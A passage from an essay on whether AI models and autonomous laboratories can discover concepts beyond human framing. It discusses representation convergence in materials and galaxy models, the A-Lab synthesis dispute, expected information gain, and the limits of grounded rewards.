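*Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (Li and Walsh, 2025) compares seven models that predict the forces between atoms. It describes each atom by its similarity to a fixed set of reference atoms, which puts all seven models on the same axes. Elements from the same group of the periodic table then clustered together in every model. They didn't in an untrained network, so the method alone doesn't produce the pattern. But neighbour agreement between the models stayed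 below 0.38, and their representations of the difference between two crystal forms of titanium dioxide matched poorly. The models therefore have a similar overall layout but different neighbours, which is almost the reverse of the result for vision and language. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Chorna, Tisi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models of this type encode chemistry in markedly different ways.

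Even a single model may fail to connect two human descriptions of the same thing. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) gave language models the name of a molecule and looked for the closest match among the SMILES strings of 896 molecules. The correct string ranked first between 0.7 and 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

### Galaxies through different telescopes

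In astronomy, different instruments can observe the same objects. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, gave galaxy images from several telescopes to eleven families of models, most of which had learned from everyday pictures. The models that best predicted a galaxy's mass, rate of star formation and *redshift* (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance) were also the most consistent across telescopes in which galaxies they represented as neighbours. This pattern held even between images and spectra, which have little in common as raw data. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another measure of similarity between representations, mostly showed no such link.

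This is some of the best evidence for convergence on something real, but it still involves human framing. The team reduced the images to three colour channels to suit models trained on ordinary photographs. The reference values for mass and redshift came from software that matches a galaxy's light to theoretical templates.

In October 2026 Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, tested whether the shared arrangement is useful. They found significant neighbour agreement in all 139 comparisons. They then trained a simple formula to predict redshift from a model's numbers for one telescope, and applied it to the same model's numbers for another. The average *R*² was 0.503 within one survey. Across surveys it was always negative (median −1.43), meaning the formula's predictions were worse than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy.

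Suppose three galaxies have redshifts 1, 2 and 3. A model encodes them as 1, 2 and 3 from one telescope's data and as 4, 5 and 6 from another's. Each galaxy has the same neighbours in both encodings, but a formula that takes the encoded number as the redshift is wrong by 3 each time for the second telescope, so *R*² = 1 − 27/2 = −12.5. Subtracting 3 would correct every error. The failure that Duraphe and colleagues found may be partly of this easily corrected kind, and they point to earlier work in which retraining or adapting a model improved transfer between surveys. They tested the stricter claim that models already encode galaxies the same way for every telescope, and that claim is false.

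Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the realist reading. When they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, most of the neighbour agreement remained. Borrell and colleagues had found that removing the directions for mass, star formation and redshift reduced the agreement. Both results can be true if known physics accounts for some of the shared arrangement and something else accounts for the rest. The rest might come from a property of galaxies that nobody measured, or from something as ordinary as the angle at which each galaxy lies.

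Similarity scores can't distinguish between these. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this difficulty to the disjunction problem in philosophy. An internal state that occurs whenever a horse is present may stand for horses, or for horses and anything that looks like a horse in bad light, and correlation alone can't show which. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects Huh and colleagues' account of what they align with. It argues that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution isn't a representation.

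Agreement with other models is also an awkward test for a model meant to escape existing ideas, because a model that had found something new would resemble the others less. Edamadaka and colleagues found that MACE-OFF, a model of small molecules, predicted energies well on a standard dataset but had a representation unlike those of the other strong models. They concluded that its solution worked only for a narrow range of molecules. They couldn't have inferred this from the low similarity score alone, since a discovery would have produced one too. The stronger evidence was a broader set of chemical tests, on which a rival model did much better.

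## When AI chooses the experiments and designs the instruments

A model trained on an archive can't recover what the archive left out, but an AI system that runs its own experiments can measure it. Silver and Sutton base their argument on such agents. Several groups have built laboratories that run the cycle of hypothesis, experiment, result and revision.

### Picking the most informative experiment

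Suppose a chemist has made a powder containing two metals. If the crystal is *ordered*, each metal has its own places in the repeating pattern of atoms. If it is *disordered*, the metals share places at random. The chemist thinks the two cases are equally likely and has to choose what to measure next.

A standard method, which goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956, is to choose the experiment with the largest *expected information gain*:

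EIG(*e*) = *H*(before) − Σ*ᵧ* *P*(*y*|*e*) *H*(after *y*).

Here *e* is an experiment and *y* is one of its possible results. *H* is the uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the probabilities *p* of the hypotheses. The gain equals the mutual information between the hypothesis and the result.

If a crystal is equally likely to be ordered or disordered, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose a long X-ray scan shows an extra line 90 per cent of the time if the crystal is ordered and 10 per cent of the time if it is disordered. The probability of order rises to 0.9 if the line appears and falls to 0.1 if it doesn't. Either result leaves an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain from the scan is 0.53 bits.

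The chemist could instead measure the composition of individual grains. Every grain has the same composition whether the crystal is ordered or disordered, so this experiment has an expected gain of zero.

But the powder might be a mixture of two known compounds whose combined X-ray pattern resembles that of the intended crystal. Suppose the chemist gives this a probability of 20 per cent, gives each of the other two possibilities 40 per cent, and expects a mixture to show the extra line half the time.

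| Experiment | Result | If ordered | If disordered | If a mixture | Gain without the mixture | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long X-ray scan | Extra line appears | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Grain-by-grain composition | Grains differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |

The experiment that was useless is now the better one, although the powder and the instruments have not changed. Expected information gain ranks experiments only within a given set of hypotheses, which someone or something else has to supply.

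A system can partly guard against a missing hypothesis by flagging results that are improbable under all its hypotheses, much as anomaly triggers flag unusual collisions. That wouldn't help here, because a mixture that shows the extra line looks like an ordinary ordered crystal.

The ranking also covers only experiments a laboratory can carry out. A chemist who cannot examine single grains could add the mixture to the list of hypotheses and still have no better experiment than the long scan.

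### The A-Lab

The best-documented attempt to automate the whole cycle of choosing, running and interpreting experiments is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). Software chose a recipe for a target compound. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground the product and put it in an X-ray machine. Neural networks then estimated which compounds the product contained. If the target made up half of the product or less, the software chose another recipe. In 17 days the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and the original paper reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets.

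The A-Lab chose its experiments using ideas about how solids react, rather than by expected information gain. Its algorithm assumed that solids usually react two at a time, and it kept a list of the pairs that had reacted. It also avoided recipes that passed through a very stable intermediate compound, because such recipes leave little energy to drive the last reaction. In one case, an early recipe left only 8 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. The A-Lab found another route that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield of the target rose by about 70 per cent.

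People had already narrowed the search. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. The team excluded compounds containing rare, toxic or radioactive elements, those with only one or two elements, and those predicted to react with air. From the remaining 146 candidates, they kept the ones whose ingredients were easy to get.

The first recipes for each target also drew on human writing. A model trained on 33,343 procedures from published papers suggested them by analogy with similar known materials. Of the 36 compounds that the team now counts as made, 30 came from these suggestions. The A-Lab's own loop of trial and revision produced the other six.

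The results also depended on which actions the algorithm could choose. Of the 17 targets that failed outright, 11 did not form because the reactions were too slow. Chemists routinely deal with slow reactions by regrinding the powder and heating it again, but the algorithm did not have this option. When team members did it by hand, they obtained two more of the targets.

### The dispute over ordered crystals

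Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that none was new. They praised the robotics and the choice of recipes but objected to how the software had analyzed the X-ray patterns.

X-rays scattered by a powder form a series of lines whose positions and strengths depend on how the atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's neural networks compared each measured pattern with patterns simulated from known compounds and the target. Software then checked the match by *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

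The model of the target came from the Materials Project, which lists every compound as ordered because its calculations can't represent a place in a crystal that is half one metal and half another. Metals often share places in real crystals. Leeman and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Most of the rest were better explained by other known compounds or by mixtures of them.

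A row of atoms that alternates between metals A and B shows why this mistake is easy to make. Let *f* be how strongly an atom scatters X-rays, which is roughly proportional to its number of electrons. The main line has a strength of (*f*_A + *f*_B)², and the alternation adds an extra line with a strength of (*f*_A − *f*_B)². Mixing the metals at random removes only the extra line. For molybdenum (42 electrons) and iridium (77), the extra line has (35/119)², or about 9 per cent, of the main line's strength. For iron (26) and cobalt (27), it has (1/53)², or about 0.04 per cent, so noise would easily hide it. When the extra line is hidden, software that can try only the ordered model will get a good fit whether the crystal is ordered or not.

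Leeman and colleagues also criticise looking only for evidence that the target is present. They argue that anyone who claims a new material should first try to explain the pattern with known materials. In terms of expected information gain, this means adding the missing hypotheses to the list.

Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* to the 2023 paper that they had meant "novel" to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. Then they refitted the patterns by hand and checked whether known compounds could explain them. They confirmed 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive, because X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from known compounds.

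The correction settles less of the dispute than it appears to, because the two groups define success differently. When the A-Lab makes a partly disordered version of a target, Szymanski and colleagues count it as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as the known disordered material. The A-Lab could therefore have made 36 of its targets without discovering any new materials. Its work is still good evidence that robots and software can plan and carry out syntheses.

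The disputed assumption came from physicists' calculations, which needed ordered crystals, and not from the X-ray machine. The database listed the structures they had calculated, and the software looked for those structures. An autonomous laboratory therefore carried a human simplification through its entire loop without any person having to repeat it.

### What newer laboratories do differently

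Automatic reading of X-ray patterns has improved since 2023, and some laboratories have also gone back to having people check the results. A program called *Dara* (2025), which the A-Lab now uses, considers several sets of compounds that could explain a pattern and ranks them by how well they fit. For *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), the A-Lab produced 1,035 samples, Dara identified the compounds in them, and human experts evaluated its answers. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) followed a similar procedure for 240 syntheses, with a diffraction specialist checking every automatic fit against alternatives.

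The predictions themselves still handle disorder poorly. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so. Only three were unreported compounds that formed a predicted ordered structure. Ten formed disordered relatives of the predicted crystal. For nine of those ten, a model using only the chemical formula had already estimated the chance of disorder at above 50 per cent, so the databases lack information that would be fairly easy to add.

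Checking whether a compound is new turned out to be difficult as well. The Materials Project labelled the compound YSnCu as theoretical even though the standard catalogue of known crystals contains it. Di Gianluca and colleagues also mention that a generative AI model proposed a material chemists had first made in 1971.

They contrast their results with an earlier project that predicted and then made compounds from a single chemical family, obtaining 15 of its 16 targets in the predicted ordered form. They suggest this may be because chemists have well-developed intuitions about which members of that family are stable. If so, a narrower search that used more human knowledge produced more real discoveries per attempt, though it could only find members of a family that people had picked.

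### Nature as a training environment

The company Periodic Labs wants to go further and train AI on the results of experiments. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, founded it with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the A-Lab paper's authors. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company calls intelligence necessary but not sufficient for science, since "new knowledge is created when ideas are found to be consistent with reality". It says that autonomous laboratories produce large amounts of data that exist nowhere else, including the negative results that scientists seldom publish, and that they give an AI system the means to act. One of the company's goals is to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures.

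In reinforcement learning (RL), the *environment* is whatever a system acts on and gets its rewards from, such as the game for a Go program. Periodic Labs wants to use experiments as the environment. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, an investment firm's profile of the company, quotes the company's slogan as "nature is our RL environment".

Fedus thinks this is needed because a reward learned from people's preferences between two answers is not very sensitive to whether either answer is correct. He gave this reason in an interview reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). The article adds that AI has advanced so fast in mathematics partly because a proof checker can verify a proof. No similar tool can determine whether a new alloy will crack when heated.

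Periodic Labs released its first model, Periodic Neon, in September 2026. Neon has about a trillion parameters, and the company trained it further on data from its own laboratory. It interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, the step where the A-Lab went wrong, and it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic Labs built. This shows that laboratory data can improve a model at a laboratory task. Because the task is to name the compounds in a sample, the result is not yet evidence that such training leads to concepts people don't have.

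Physical experiments are also slow. The A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day in 2023. At that rate it would need some 13,000 years to reach the hundred million attempts that AlphaProof generated in formal mathematics. Silver and Sutton accept that real-world trials limit how quickly such systems can advance. With so few trials, a laboratory has a strong reason to start from published recipes and calculated energies, which reintroduce human framing.

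Simulators are much faster than physical experiments, but a simulated success can be hard to turn into a real one. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether language models can find new insulating materials that conduct heat well enough for stacked computer chips. All seven models the company tested found candidates that were calculated to be stable, and the best model averaged four per run. Only one candidate across all the models had a plausible synthesis route.

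### Detectors that nobody had thought of

Measuring something new may require a new instrument, and AI can also help design one. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a computer search to design gravitational-wave detectors. Detectors such as LIGO split a laser beam, send the parts along different paths and recombine them, so that a tiny change in a path's length alters the light that comes out. People have tried very few of the enormous number of ways to arrange the mirrors, lasers and other components.

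Searching through separate layouts is difficult because a small change to a layout usually doesn't produce a small improvement. Krenn and colleagues reformulated the problem using continuous quantities. For example, a program can adjust a mirror's reflectivity smoothly between 0 and 1. Because a mirror that reflects no light has the same effect as no mirror, this adjustment also determines whether the layout includes it. The program can then improve the whole layout in small steps, much as training improves the weights of a neural network.

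The search produced 50 layouts that outperform existing designs in simulation. Krenn and colleagues then removed the parts that contributed little, so that people could understand how the layouts worked. Some used familiar physics, while others relied on ideas or generalisations that no researcher had explored.

The result counts clearly against the view that human framing keeps AI within human ideas. Although people supplied the parts and the physics, the search found combinations new to experts. The result also matters for what instruments leave out of their data, because a more sensitive detector records waves that would otherwise leave no usable trace.

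Krenn and colleagues say that the method needs a very large search space, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. People provided all of these. The simulator contains accepted physics, so the search can't find a detector that depends on an effect it leaves out. The objective was better sensitivity to gravitational waves, which Einstein's theory predicted a century before anyone detected one. Nothing in this objective favors a layout that is poor at detecting gravitational waves but happens to respond to something unknown.

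### How human the grounded rewards are

An agent that chose its own experiments and instruments would still need a measure of success. Silver and Sutton want that measure to come from *grounded rewards*, signals that arise from the environment after the agent acts. They contrast these with ratings from an expert who doesn't see an action's consequences. Their examples range from heart rate and carbon dioxide levels to exam results, profit and likes. People contribute much more to some of these signals than to others.

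| Kind of signal | Silver and Sutton's examples | What people decide | What they don't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical readings | Distance, energy consumption, carbon dioxide levels | The quantity, the unit and where to put the sensor | The value |
| Bodily readings | Heart rate, sleep duration | What counts as being asleep | How fast the heart beats |
| Reported feelings | Pain, tiredness, whether a cake was tasty | The question and the scale | How the person feels |
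| Simulator outputs | Tensile strength, stiffness | The equations and approximations | What follows from them |
| Institutional scores | Exam results, profit, likes | The rules that create the score | How someone performs under them |

Human choices shape a carbon dioxide reading, but the air contains the gas whatever people call it. An exam result, by contrast, would not exist without examiners. When an AI agent teaches a student Spanish, the exam result is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense because the student sits the exam after the lessons, but the examiners decided beforehand which parts of Spanish to test. Much of the human judgement therefore goes into writing the exam rather than rating the agent's lessons.

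Silver and Sutton describe the simulator's outputs as measurements, but no sample of material is involved. An agent rewarded with these outputs learns about the simulator's equations, just as a network trained on JPL's orbits learns about JPL's equations. Pursuing a high score also makes the errors worse. Suppose 1,000 candidate materials all have a true strength of 100, and the simulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 10. The highest simulated score will be about 132 on average, so the agent will pick a material that looks a third stronger than it is. Choosing the best of many noisy matches produced the false portrait of Einstein in the same way.

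### Which assumptions feedback can expose

In response to the objection that people choose the rewards, Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network combine many signals into a single reward, and that the user's satisfaction adjust how it combines them. If an agent pursued the wrong signal, its user's dissatisfaction would change the reward. They also argue that an agent in contact with the world can test its inherited assumptions, because false ones lead to bad results. They admit that this does not guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

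The adjustment works in simple cases. Suppose a fitness agent can recommend plan A, which scores 9 for exercise and 5 for sleep, or plan B, which scores 6 and 8. With weights of 0.8 on exercise and 0.2 on sleep, A totals 8.2 and B totals 6.4, so the agent recommends A. The user complains of tiredness, and the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6. A's total is then 6.6 and B's is 7.2, so the agent switches to B.

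Plan C has the same exercise and sleep scores as B but also lowers blood pressure, so no choice of weights can make the agent prefer C to B. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so the user probably won't complain either. The adjustment can rebalance the recorded signals, but it can't respond to something that the sensors don't record and the user doesn't notice.

Feedback from experiments did work in some A-Lab cases. All attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, although calculations had put LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the most stable alternatives. A compound that unstable should not keep forming, so Szymanski and colleagues concluded that its calculated energy was probably wrong. They traced another failure to a poor approximation in the Materials Project. The experiments exposed the theory built into the calculated values, though people diagnosed the problems afterwards.

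The assumption that crystals are ordered was not discovered this way, because it affected how the A-Lab measured success. The software stopped looking for a better recipe when it identified more than half of a sample as the target. When it mistook a disordered crystal for an ordered target, it therefore counted the search as a success and ended it, so more robots or more days would have produced more of these mistakes.

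In general, feedback can't separate two possible states of the world, *W*₁ and *W*₂, if

*P*(*y*|*a*, *W*₁) = *P*(*y*|*a*, *W*₂)

for every action *a* that the agent can take and every result *y* that it records. Ordered and disordered mixtures of iron and cobalt come very close to this when X-rays are the only probe. The way out is to add an action. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei instead of electrons, and iron nuclei scatter them almost four times as strongly as cobalt nuclei do. In the alternating row of atoms, this raises the extra line from 0.04 per cent of the main line's strength to about 34 per cent. An agent could learn to ask for neutrons if it had both hypotheses on its list and access to a neutron source. Chang's account of thermometers has the same lesson, since scientists corrected their early instruments with later ones that did not share all the same assumptions.

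Some framing makes no claim about the world, so no result can contradict it. Whether a disordered version of a predicted crystal counts as a new material is partly a matter of such framing. Leeman and colleagues point out that researchers in different fields might disagree about whether silicon with a trace of impurity is a different material from pure silicon. An experiment can show that the two conduct electricity very differently, which gives engineers a good reason to distinguish them, but someone still has to decide that conductivity is the property that matters.
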